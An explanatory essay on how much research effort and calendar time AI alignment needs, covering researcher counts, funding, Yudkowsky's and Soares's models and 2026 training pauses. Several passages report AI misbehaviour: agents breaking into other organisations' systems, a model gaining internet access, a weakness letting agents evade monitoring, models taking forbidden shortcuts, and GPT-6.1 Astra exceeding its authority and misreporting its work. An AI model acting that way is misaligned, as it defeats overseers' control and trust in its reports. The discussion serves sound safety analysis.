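# Estimates of the research effort and time needed to solve AI alignment

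## What is being estimated, and in what units

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In a large part of that training, people or other AI systems rate the system's answers, and highly rated answers are made more likely. This works fairly well as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. It gives much weaker assurance when a system produces a business plan or a hundred thousand lines of code that nobody can fully check, because training then rewards whatever looks right. Alignment researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check, to find out what goes on inside them, and to tell whether they are being honest.

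People estimate how much alignment work remains because decisions depend on the answer. A government considering slowing AI development has to say for how long. A company six months ahead of its rivals would like to know whether six months of extra care would be enough. Published estimates range from a few months of additional engineering to many decades of research, and much of that range comes from people measuring different things.

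### Five quantities

An estimate of "how much work alignment needs" can refer to any of these:

- Total effort, in researcher-years. One researcher-year is one full-time researcher working for one year, so ten people who work for three years put in 30.
- Serial time, in years. This is the least calendar time the work needs however many people join, because each step depends on the one before.
- Calendar time at the present rate of work: how long the job takes if the field stays about as large as it is now, or keeps growing as it has been.
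- The extra-time ratio, which is the time needed to build an aligned system divided by the time needed to build an equally capable one without regard to alignment. A ratio of 1.1 means a tenth longer.
- Money.

Suppose two researchers, Mara and Joel, agree that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years, a round figure that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also uses in a model of alignment work. Mara thinks any number of people can share the work without losing efficiency. Joel thinks it comes in eight equal stages, each of which takes at least a year because it builds on the results of the previous one. With 100 people, both expect the work to take ten years, because each of Joel's stages would take 15 months, which is longer than his one-year minimum. With 1,000 people, Mara expects it to take one year and Joel expects eight.

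In general, if the work requires total effort *W* and serial time *S*, *N* people need at least the larger of *W*/*N* and *S* to finish it. While the field is small, *W*/*N* is larger, so Mara and Joel's disagreement only matters when someone proposes hiring a lot of people.

The extra-time ratio can change even when all of this stays the same. Suppose a very capable system takes ten years to build, alignment researchers work alongside the builders throughout, and final checks and retraining then delay the release by six months. The ratio is 1.05. One observer could truthfully report that alignment took a decade, and another that it took six months. If the same decade of alignment research had begun in year eight, the aligned system would have arrived in year 18 and the ratio would have been 1.8, even though the problem was just as hard.

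Money is the easiest of the five to increase and probably the least informative. It pays for salaries and computing power, but it can't recover a year in which Joel's third stage had to wait for his second.

### What counts as solved

All five numbers depend on where the work stops, and people who write about alignment have at least two stopping points in mind.

The modest target is an AI system trustworthy enough to continue the research. It has to do honest, competent alignment work at its own level of capability, perhaps under close human supervision, but it doesn't have to be safe at every level. It then takes over aligning its successors. The demanding target is a method that still works for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Aiming for the modest target shifts the remaining work from human researchers to AI systems, so an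 estimate in human researcher-years leaves that work out.

To use invented numbers, one person could consistently believe that the modest target needs 2,000 more researcher-years and the demanding one 100,000. If one newspaper quotes the smaller figure and another the larger, readers will see a fiftyfold disagreement where there is none. Conversely, two people who both say "ten years" may hold very different views of the difficulty if one means until AI can take over the research and the other means until nobody needs to worry.

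The effort required depends on the standard of proof about as much as on the target. Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones are left. A developer who will accept a one-in-twenty chance of serious failure can stop much earlier than one who insists on one in a million. For a system its makers cannot fully check, confirming that a method works could well take more effort than developing it.

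Some critics go further and argue that alignment has no solution, because people, companies and states want incompatible things and no system could be aligned with all of them. This objection applies to a third target, alignment with humanity as a whole. It has little force against the narrower definition given at the start, which counts a system as aligned if it faithfully does what one ordinary user intends. But a person with the broad target in mind will answer "never" when asked how long alignment will take, while an engineer with the narrower target will give a number of years.

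Two estimates can be compared only if their authors say how capable the system is, what it must be trusted with, and how sure people must be that this trust is justified.

### How many people have worked on it

The most detailed head counts come from Stephen McAleese, who published the first in 2022 as *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He went through organisations one by one and estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety (two half-time people make one full-time equivalent) and about 100 in policy and other non-technical work. Much of this relied on judgement. For example, he started from about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" to cover governance researchers outside the organisations on his list, found about eight people he had not already counted, and entered ten.

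McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 and got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each one's staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Two published versions of the technical table give 604 and 620 people, at just under 70 active organisations. The curve he fitted to the technical staff numbers rises by 21 per cent a year. At that rate, there would be roughly 730 technical staff in autumn 2026.

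The doubling from 300 to 600 is partly real growth and partly better searching. For 2016, the newer dataset has more than 100 technical researchers, while the older one has fewer than 50.

McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations, as he agreed when readers raised the point. That leaves out university researchers who do alignment work under another name and company engineers who spend part of their week on it. Even the listed groups seem to be larger than the table shows. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, against 10 in the table, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30.

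The count includes only one group in China, a group of ten at Peking University, partly because the search missed some people and partly because full-time posts there are scarce. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work in China has almost no funding, and a graduate who cares about AI risk can expect an underfunded PhD place, one of a handful of jobs, or a different career with safety as a hobby. A count of full-time posts includes very little of this work.

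There is also an overcount in the 2025 technical table. About a fifth of the people in it work at organisations listed under evaluations, AI security or forecasting. This work is useful to alignment, and some evaluators test for alignment directly, but much of it is not alignment research in the strict sense.

### A rough cumulative total

The staff numbers and founding dates in McAleese's table allow a rough estimate of all the work since 2010. If every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened (the simplification behind his growth curve), the total by the end of 2025 is about 3,400 researcher-years. That is too high, since it would mean Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. If each organisation instead began with one person and grew steadily, the total is about 1,900. Smooth growth from 30 people in 2015 (one researcher's recollection of the upper limit at the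 time) to 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 would give about 2,450.

Adding about 700 for 2026 brings the middle estimate to a little over 3,000 researcher-years by the end of the year. Counting researchers missing from the lists could double the figure, and using a strict definition of alignment would cut it by a fifth or more, so anything from 2,000 to 8,000 seems defensible.

Even on these rough numbers, about two-thirds of all work on the problem has been done since the start of 2023, so the field is young in terms of labour, although its oldest institute dates from 2000. The field passed 1,000 researcher-years around the end of 2022. Anyone who thinks 1,000 would have been enough has to explain why the problem is still open. The steps that must be done in sequence may take longer than the labour does, or most of those years may have contributed little.

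### How much money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. A single grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

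The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, covers the other funders. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. These totals include policy work and count some money twice, when one fund gives through another. They also leave out AI companies' spending on their own alignment teams, which could be large, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ some of the biggest groups in McAleese's table.

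Coefficient Giving's $351 million divided by 600 researchers is $585,000 each, but this figure means very little because part of the money pays for computing power, security and training programmes, many of the 600 draw company salaries, and a commitment made in one year may pay for work over the next two or three. The number of researchers also doesn't rise in step with funding. Philanthropic commitments look set to triple within a year, and nothing in the head count record suggests that the number of researchers will too. Coefficient Giving's explanation is that organisations need calendar time to hire and expand, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

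Classifying funding by a lab's label can also be misleading. Singh, citing *The Economist*, reports that 29 new independent AI laboratories raised a combined $23 billion over two years, and that one of them, Safe Superintelligence Inc., has raised $8 billion. Its stated plan is to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $8 billion goes to each, so counting the whole amount as alignment funding would be a mistake.

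### Why one researcher-year is not worth another

A head count gives everyone's year equal weight. A quality-adjusted total weights each person's time by how much their work advances the solution compared with the work of a reference researcher. For example, if one member of a ten-person team has a weight of 5 and the other nine have 0.2 each, the team puts in ten researcher-years annually but only 6.8 quality-adjusted ones. It would lose nearly three-quarters of its quality-adjusted total if the strongest member left.

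Experience is one reason for the weights to differ. MATS Research, which trains new alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found too few senior researchers to supervise the junior ones. A beginner who takes up much of a good researcher's time may reduce total output in the first year. The interviews also suggest that AI tools are increasing what a person has to contribute, so a junior researcher's year might be worth less in 2026 than in 2020, while a senior researcher's year, with good tools, might be worth more.

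The choice of topic probably matters more than either. Early in 2023, when McAleese's count was about 300, about seven of OpenAI's some 400 employees were on its team for aligning systems beyond human ability. If the demanding target is the right one and only that kind of work contributes to it, most of the 300 should get a weight close to zero.

The weight given to each researcher may also depend on the size of the field. Some people in the field think newcomers mostly join existing lines of research, take up the time of the few who might find a new one, and push everybody towards measurable but unimportant results, so that ten thousand researchers could achieve less than twenty would. Others reply that there are still surprisingly few lines of research, and that more people would make more attempts, with a better chance that one of them is right. I think the reply is stronger for a field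 of a few hundred than for one of ten thousand, though it assumes that the newcomers try something different.

The weights reflect the estimator's opinion of current research, because no one can know which work mattered until alignment is solved. Someone who thinks almost all of that research fails to address the core problem can accept a total of 3,000 researcher-years so far and still put the quality-adjusted figure at 50.

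## How much longer an aligned system takes to build than an unaligned one

For a company with rivals close behind it, the total effort matters less than how much longer, proportionally, an aligned system takes to build than an unaligned one. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a lower bound. He was answering people who accepted that a very intelligent system could have any goal but doubted that giving it the right one would slow development much.

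### Yudkowsky's proposition

Yudkowsky compares two projects that have similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable. In the first, a responsible team hurries wherever it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent, and builds an aligned advanced AI. In the second, a team cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. He proposes that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50 per cent more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

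If the careless project takes *T* years, the careful one therefore takes at least *T* + min(*T*/2, 2).

| Careless project | Minimum extra time | Careful project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 2 years | 12 years | 1.2 |

Above four years the two-year cap takes over, so a decade-long project needs only a fifth more time to satisfy the rule.

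A 25 per cent chance of success is a low standard. A team could meet it and still fail nearly three times in four, and a team that wanted to be 95 per cent sure would presumably need longer. The careful team may also stop at a limited system, while the careless one goes on to build superintelligence. If the limited system already takes 50 per cent longer, an aligned system as capable as the careless team's would take at least that long.

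### The argument for it

Yudkowsky starts from a premise his readers had mostly accepted, that making a system more capable doesn't also make it aligned. A system can become very good at predicting the world without picking up what its developers want from it, so someone has to align it separately.

He then argues that strict engineering requirements normally add at least half to a project's development time. He thinks a single such requirement is enough, such as that the product be safe, work in conditions nobody could test beforehand, or never fail catastrophically even once. An aligned AI has to meet all of these. Engineers check a space probe at length because they can't repair it after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket, he says, goes into stopping it from exploding. NASA has produced nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and the developers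 of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had to keep their code more minimal than that of larger Linux systems. He thinks the useful testing of hospital equipment adds more than half, even excluding the cost of bureaucracy.

Yudkowsky can name some of the extra work. A careful team would build monitoring tools, perhaps including a second AI that inspects the first. It would send major decisions to human reviewers, and the project could then move only as fast as they did. It would keep its code off rented cloud computers, and when something strange happened, it would stop to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system seemed to work. Yudkowsky doesn't insist on these particular items, but he expects any team with a real plan to have its own list and to overbuild nearly everything on it, because nobody knows in advance which part will almost fail.

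Finally, he corrects for optimism. In an experiment he recalls, students gave nearly identical forecasts whether researchers asked for their best case or their average case, and the results were usually slightly worse than even their worst-case forecasts. A similar example from AI is the story of two undergraduates whose summer project was to solve computer vision. So a person who expects alignment to add 10 per cent may be describing the case in which nothing goes wrong. On this view, alignment could add 50 per cent in practice even if it is easy in theory.

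*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team*, a list from July 2017, gives examples of what could make an aligned system take longer to build. Its imaginary company could, if it were reckless, have an AI system improving itself within a year. Yudkowsky's rule would add at least six months to that, and several entries on the list could each take up most of the extra time. In one, the developers try to install alarms for dangerous reasoning and find the reasoning scattered across the whole system. In another, they forbid the system to think about deceiving people, and it loses the ability to ask them sensible questions. In a third, they discover that outsiders can easily trick it, and hardening it takes many months of redesign and retraining. Quick fixes won't work, because a team that only removes whatever sets off its detectors will end up with a system that is still dangerous but no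 longer sets them off.

Current language models can easily put their questions and plans into terms people understand, so the worry that a system might be unable to do this is out of date. Developers have also been able to install alarms. OpenAI now runs detectors on its most capable models' internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) during training and tests that involve tools. It is less clear how hard they are to evade. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI has told the two groups that it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

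The list's author later called the list narrow and expected the main difficulty to come earlier, when developers can see that a system is hostile but do not know how to change it. The extra time needed is then however long it takes to learn how, and a delay of a few months might achieve nothing.

### Is a space probe the right comparison?

The resemblance is that some mistakes can't be undone. If a system more capable than its developers deceived them, they might not get a second attempt. The 2017 list adds a more technical parallel. Its author has the impression that the worst bugs in the space industry usually involve a reliable component producing a wrong output that looks valid, at a bad moment, and seldom involve a program crashing. A large AI system with many interacting parts could fail in the same way.

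Yudkowsky's examples are mixed evidence about serial time, though, because several of them measure money or labour. NASA code that costs a hundred times as much per line doesn't take a hundred times as long, since many reviewers can work at once. The examples support his proposition only where one check has to wait for another, as when a long test can't begin until the design is finished. He also chose cases where safety takes a lot of extra money or work. His list leaves out seat belts, for example, which add very little to the time it takes to design a car.

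A more serious difference is that AI developers currently get more than one attempt. They can test a model, release it to a few users, withdraw it and retrain it. Nobody builds language models to the standard of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, and so far developers have mostly been able to repair the failures they found. The space-probe comparison fits these models badly, but it would fit much better for a system that can hide its failures or do irreversible damage. Much of the disagreement about the ratio is therefore about how soon such systems will arrive and how much of the earlier work will still apply to them.

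Few people have published their own estimates. One author on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed what different groups' views imply about a ratio often called the "alignment tax". The author took the years humanity would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it waited until it was more than 95 per cent confident of safety, and divided them by the years it will need as things stand. The author put the ratio at roughly 1 for machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem, 1.1 to 1.5 for leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and 2 or more for many researchers at places like MIRI, with some chance of a far higher figure. These guesses were not based on a survey, and the author was only about 60 per cent confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

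Yudkowsky's 1.5 would fall at the top of the companies' range, but the two estimates use very different standards. Needing 50 per cent more time for a one-in-four chance is a much gloomier view than needing it for 95 per cent confidence.

### The case for a small ratio

People who expect a ratio close to 1 can point to how alignment has gone so far. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it with human ratings and similar methods until it behaves as an assistant. Fine-tuning has historically cost much less than pretraining, and it is much of what makes the product worth buying, because a pretrained model merely continues whatever text it receives. A company with no interest in safety would still have done most of this fine-tuning, and work that both the aligned and unaligned projects would do doesn't raise the ratio.

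Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* extends this argument to early AGI, meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some important fields. In its proposal, developers fine-tune a model and audit it at several points with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and provoking it into bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The essay hypothesizes that this process will probably produce a well-aligned model after a fairly small number of rounds, without a deep breakthrough.

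The effect on the ratio depends on how long each round takes. Suppose a project would take two years without these rounds, and the developers go through six of them. If each round takes three weeks, they add 18 weeks and the ratio is 1.17. If the developers have to throw away three months of training at each warning sign, the rounds add 18 months and the ratio is 1.75, which is above Yudkowsky's minimum. Anthropic allows for the second possibility, saying that aligning even a human-level model could be enormously slow and expensive.

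More rounds also make the tests less trustworthy, since each one selects slightly for misaligned models that can pass the audits. According to the essay, thousands of rounds might do no harm if all the proposed methods work well, but a handful could be too many with only two or three methods.

The small amount of extra time alignment takes today may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will take later. People can still check much of what current models do, and the essay predicts that its own assumptions will start to fail once systems reason much better than people. Its case for a small amount of extra time covers only the modest target of AI that can help with the research. It estimates that a definitive understanding of alignment would take "many years".

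OpenAI's recent models also show that alignment and usefulness don't always improve together. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that tempted models to take forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take them in 56 per cent of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. The later GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent at finishing tasks, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more inclined than its predecessor to exceed its authority and to misreport what it had done.

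### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers announced several delays in 2026, some of them after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

- Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, cites a later statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this probably cost a significant part of a lead of several months.
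- In the summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. That run restarted on 28 August.
- Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.
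- In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the restart date.
- At the end of September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It kept working on the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so the cost in time is unclear.
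- On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted this and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, which would make a one-year project take 1.07 times as long. Anthropic's six-week pause would make it take 1.12 times as long. Both figures are crude, and they are too high to the extent that other work continued during the pauses. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The figures also leave out the time that precautions add between pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses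 computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run, so the same work could take up to a fifth longer where computing power is the limit.

Only part of this time went on alignment. OpenAI spent the September pause on containment, patching software and tightening network restrictions to limit what a model could reach if it misbehaved. In August it had slowed Astra's release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay serves both security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes new restricted computing clusters that make the model harder to steal, and a transfer of more than 100 staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's share prospectus, as Tech Trenches quotes it, attributed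 the delay to the need to protect the model from theft.

A company that didn't care about alignment would still want to prevent theft, so time spent on preventing it mostly counts on both sides of the ratio. Containment is harder to assign, because developers need it largely when they can't rely on a model to behave. OpenAI says it wants future models to be aligned well enough that its monitoring safeguards never have to act. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the clearest case of a delay for alignment, but it is also the only one without a stated length.

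Outsiders can't confirm most of these dates. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Tech Trenches believes the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that only Anthropic saw the original.

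Even if every date is right, the delays show how much time companies were willing to lose, which may be far less than alignment needs. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The short delays also don't refute Yudkowsky's proposition, which concerns a far more capable system than anyone has yet built.

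A week of delay also means more lost progress than it used to. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

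## Whether years matter more than the number of researchers

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that hiring more alignment researchers is not interchangeable with delaying advanced AI. A six-week delay gives every researcher six more weeks, and hiring more people can produce the same number of researcher-weeks without the expense of slowing AI down. But Soares thinks alignment includes work that extra people can't speed up, and that this is the work most likely to be unfinished when advanced AI arrives.

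### Soares's model

Soares gives an example in which aligning artificial general intelligence takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into pieces that take one person five years each, and people can work on all of them at once. The remaining 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of those four faster.

Forty people could then do everything in 25 years. Four of them would take the long pieces, and the other 36 would each do five short pieces. Twenty people would need 50 years. Four thousand people would still need 25 years, and most of them would soon run out of work.

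Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a line of research would complete all 900 years of the divisible work but bring AGI two years closer. If the field pursues it, the four people on the long pieces will have put in only 96 researcher-years when AGI arrives in 24 years, so the field will have done 996 of the 1,000 and will still fail. If the field doesn't pursue it, 36 people could do the 900 years of divisible work with a year to spare.

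Soares made these numbers up to illustrate the point, and says his real picture is more complicated. They are also the worst case for the trade. With a 25-year minimum, losing two years is only decisive if AGI would otherwise arrive in 25 to 27 years. If AGI were 40 years away, the field would still have enough time after the trade, and if it were 15 years away, the field would fail even without the trade. Soares's own median forecast for AGI was less than "decades", so on the toy numbers the field would probably fail anyway. He replies that when he imagines things going well, he usually imagines having more time.

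The loss looks smaller if nobody knows how long the serial work takes. Suppose it is equally likely to take any length of time from 5 to 45 years. With 26 years available, the chance of finishing is 52.5 per cent, and with 24 years it is 47.5 per cent. Losing two years therefore lowers the chance by five percentage points, which is a lot to give up for work that 36 people could do, but it doesn't make failure certain.

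Soares also allows for wasted labour. He suggests that a more realistic way to get his 900 years is for 1,800 people to work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. Only 5 per cent of those 18,000 researcher-years would be useful. At the same rate, the field's roughly 3,000 researcher-years so far would amount to about 150 useful ones.

### The four steps of his argument

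Soares's case doesn't depend on the figure of 25 years. It goes roughly like this:

1. Aligning AGI requires concepts that nobody has yet.
2. Concepts of that kind come from years of one person's concentrated work, or from a new generation of researchers.
3. Once AGI is close, only a few years will be left.
4. So research that speeds up AI in order to get more divisible alignment work done is a bad trade, because it uses up the scarcer resource.

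Soares bases the second step on the history of mathematics and physics. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without a researcher going away for a few years to rework the basic ideas. He also thinks that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, and that the next generation learns the flawed version well enough to understand the problem but is young enough to approach it from a new direction. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth gains acceptance mainly because its opponents die and younger people grow up used to it. If alignment has to go through three rounds of this, Soares doubts that a field of any size could manage it in five years, and he thinks even 25 would be quick.

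For the third step, he expects several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time. He thinks most of the important ideas will be public by then, companies will be bad at preventing theft, and excited people will convince themselves it is fine to carry on. The short training pauses of 2026 fit this fairly well. Governments could enforce a longer delay, but a researcher choosing a project today can't count on one.

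Soares imagines a conscientious AI capabilities researcher objecting that the last few years before AGI will contain an enormous number of researcher-years, because the best minds will join in once there is a misaligned system to study. In a 2018 interview, Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, also said he expected many more machine learning researchers to take up the problem as it became obviously serious. Soares replies to the objection that even if all these researchers came, they could help only with the part of the work that can be divided among them.

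### Does alignment need new concepts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, illustrated the first step in 2022 by imagining a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. He thinks people with this textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. On this view, nearly all the time is spent finding out which ideas are right, and little of it on engineering.

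His example of such an idea comes from neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a simple mathematical rule to its input. For decades most researchers used S-shaped rules called sigmoids, which make networks with many layers hard to train because the training signal fades as it passes through the layers. A much simpler rule, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, works far better, and anyone who had known this in advance could have used it the same afternoon.

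The example supports the claim that good ideas are scarce, but it doesn't show that they have to come in sequence. With enough computers, a hundred teams could have tested a hundred rules at the same time, and one of them would probably have tried this one. Missing knowledge forces researchers to work in sequence only if they need one discovery before they can look for the next. In explaining why alignment is so hard, Yudkowsky himself puts more weight on the lack of a second attempt.

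A common response to Soares is that alignment is now an empirical subject, and that the work of testing existing models is easy to divide. He agrees that such work divides well, and can even imagine most of the total labour coming from many people studying the first artificial mind. But in his example, nine-tenths of the work is already divisible. Raising that share to 99 per cent wouldn't shorten the job if the last 1 per cent still took 25 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

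Answering him requires showing that the long pieces of conceptual work are unnecessary, or much shorter than he thinks. That argument is reasonable for the modest target of an AI system trustworthy enough to take over the research. Anthropic's proposal for repeated audits and retraining doesn't depend on a deep breakthrough, and developers have already improved their models' behaviour without a theory of minds. But progress has been uneven, and GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse in some ways than GPT-6 Astra. This could be a sign that fixes won't last while key concepts are missing, or it could be a normal part of debugging, and a few model generations are not enough to tell which.

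Soares's first step looks stronger for the demanding target, a method that still works on superintelligence. People can't test a method directly on a system that doesn't exist, so they would need some kind of theory to justify believing that results from weaker systems will carry over. AI systems might be able to develop that theory, in which case the serial time would depend on how fast they think and run experiments.

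### Can several people find a concept sooner?

The work in Soares's historical examples was less solitary than it sounds. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him with the mathematics. Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry in about a dozen years, much of it with a co-author, Jean Dieudonné, and a seminar of collaborators. Both cases suggest that deep conceptual work takes years, but neither suggests that it takes 25. Quantum mechanics fits that figure better. Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and the full theory arrived around 1925, partly thanks to people born after 1900.

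Even when one person has to do a piece of work from start to finish, several people can attempt it separately, and the field needs only the fastest attempt. Suppose an attempt at one of the long pieces is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 40 years, with an average of 25. With *n* independent attempts, the expected time to the first success is 10 + 30/(*n* + 1) years.

| Independent attempts | Expected years until the first succeeds |
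|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 13 |
| 29 | 11 |

The first few extra attempts save a lot of time and later ones save little, because nobody finishes in under ten years. With four pieces to complete, the field would have to wait for the last one to be solved, so the total would be somewhat longer. Still, a funder who took Soares's view seriously could use this as an argument for hiring more researchers, as long as they got long, secure positions and didn't all join the same project.

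The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. People who trained together and read the same papers will tend to get stuck in the same place. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes this point about automated researchers, whose copies have very similar biases. He suspects that one Einstein and one Bohr did more for quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have. The field must also be able to recognise the right answer, and people who disagree about what alignment requires may be unable to do so.

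Collaboration might also speed up a single attempt. People who have discussed this suggest giving researchers expert tutors, so that they don't spend months learning a branch of mathematics alone, and paying someone to cook for them and mow the lawn. Another suggestion is to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1 per cent succeed. However, one former academic guessed that only one in 200 to one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would get along and see a new problem similarly enough to make each other more productive.

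Before Soares proposed his model, Yudkowsky (2013) worried in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that alignment would fail because of the "total serial research depth" it required (he called an aligned system "friendly AI", or FAI). He thought alignment would be more mathematical and depend more on insight, while builders of unaligned AI could cobble a system together from many separately developed parts, so a richer world with more researchers would help them more. He concluded that slower economic growth would be good news, and said he would rather live in a world where unaligned AI was due in 2055 than in 2035.

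One reader answered that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that would otherwise happen in sequence, and that mathematicians had explored new areas fairly quickly as a result. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues instead that growth makes research more serial, in a helpful sense. If the population stays about the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can complete work that would once have needed several people, and the field loses less knowledge when someone retires. But growth gives a researcher more working time before AGI only if it speeds up the researcher more than it speeds up everybody building AI.

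Christiano also replied to Yudkowsky, and was far more sceptical. He listed five claims that the argument depends on, including that serial depth is the main difficulty in making AI safe. He didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1 per cent. He compared the argument to saying that a dam is less likely to be safe if more people work on it, because one of them might stumble on a way to build it before anyone understands it. He found the dam claim ridiculous, both in principle and on the evidence from real engineering.

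Yudkowsky answered that splitting any prediction into enough steps makes it look improbable. He gave odds of between two and four to one (67 to 80 per cent) that alignment includes problems that depend on insight and are harder to divide among researchers than the work of building unaligned AI. He added that the case for alignment being easier to divide was weaker still. Christiano doesn't seem to have changed his mind. An answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* says that he also appears to reject the idea in his 2018 interview.

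The dam comparison works best when the people who understand dams also decide when to build one. Alignment researchers don't decide when AI companies build, so a larger and faster industry can get ahead of them in a way that a larger dam project would not get ahead of dam experts. But Christiano is right that the argument needs alignment to be *more* serial than AI development, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had measurements to settle that.

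### Does faster AI progress always cost serial time?

Soares's fourth step assumes that alignment researchers who make AI more capable also bring AGI closer. But building AGI may have its own serial parts. As Trammell points out, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Companies also have to wait for chips and data centres. If those waits determine when AGI arrives, extra work on the divisible part of AI development changes the date very little. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky in 2013 was more confident that serial work limited progress in computer chips than that it limited progress in alignment. Chip research already had all the money it could use, so it had probably gained all it could from adding people, while alignment had not.

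A line of research has to supply about 8 per cent of all the progress towards AGI to bring it forward from 26 years away to 24. A line that supplied 1 per cent would bring it forward by about three months. Christiano has used this kind of reasoning to defend fine-tuning with human ratings, which also makes models more useful. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* quotes him as expecting the accidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress, and as saying that others would have developed the method anyway. But the essay argues that the harm is much greater than it looks. For example, a popular product can attract investment and competitors, and this indirect effect is hard to measure.

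A more basic difficulty for Soares is that researchers can't start some alignment work until capable models exist. A small example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. People can make little sense of the patterns a simple network learns from handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those a large network learns from varied photographs. Somebody who had studied the simple network for 20 years might have learned less than a newcomer with the large one.

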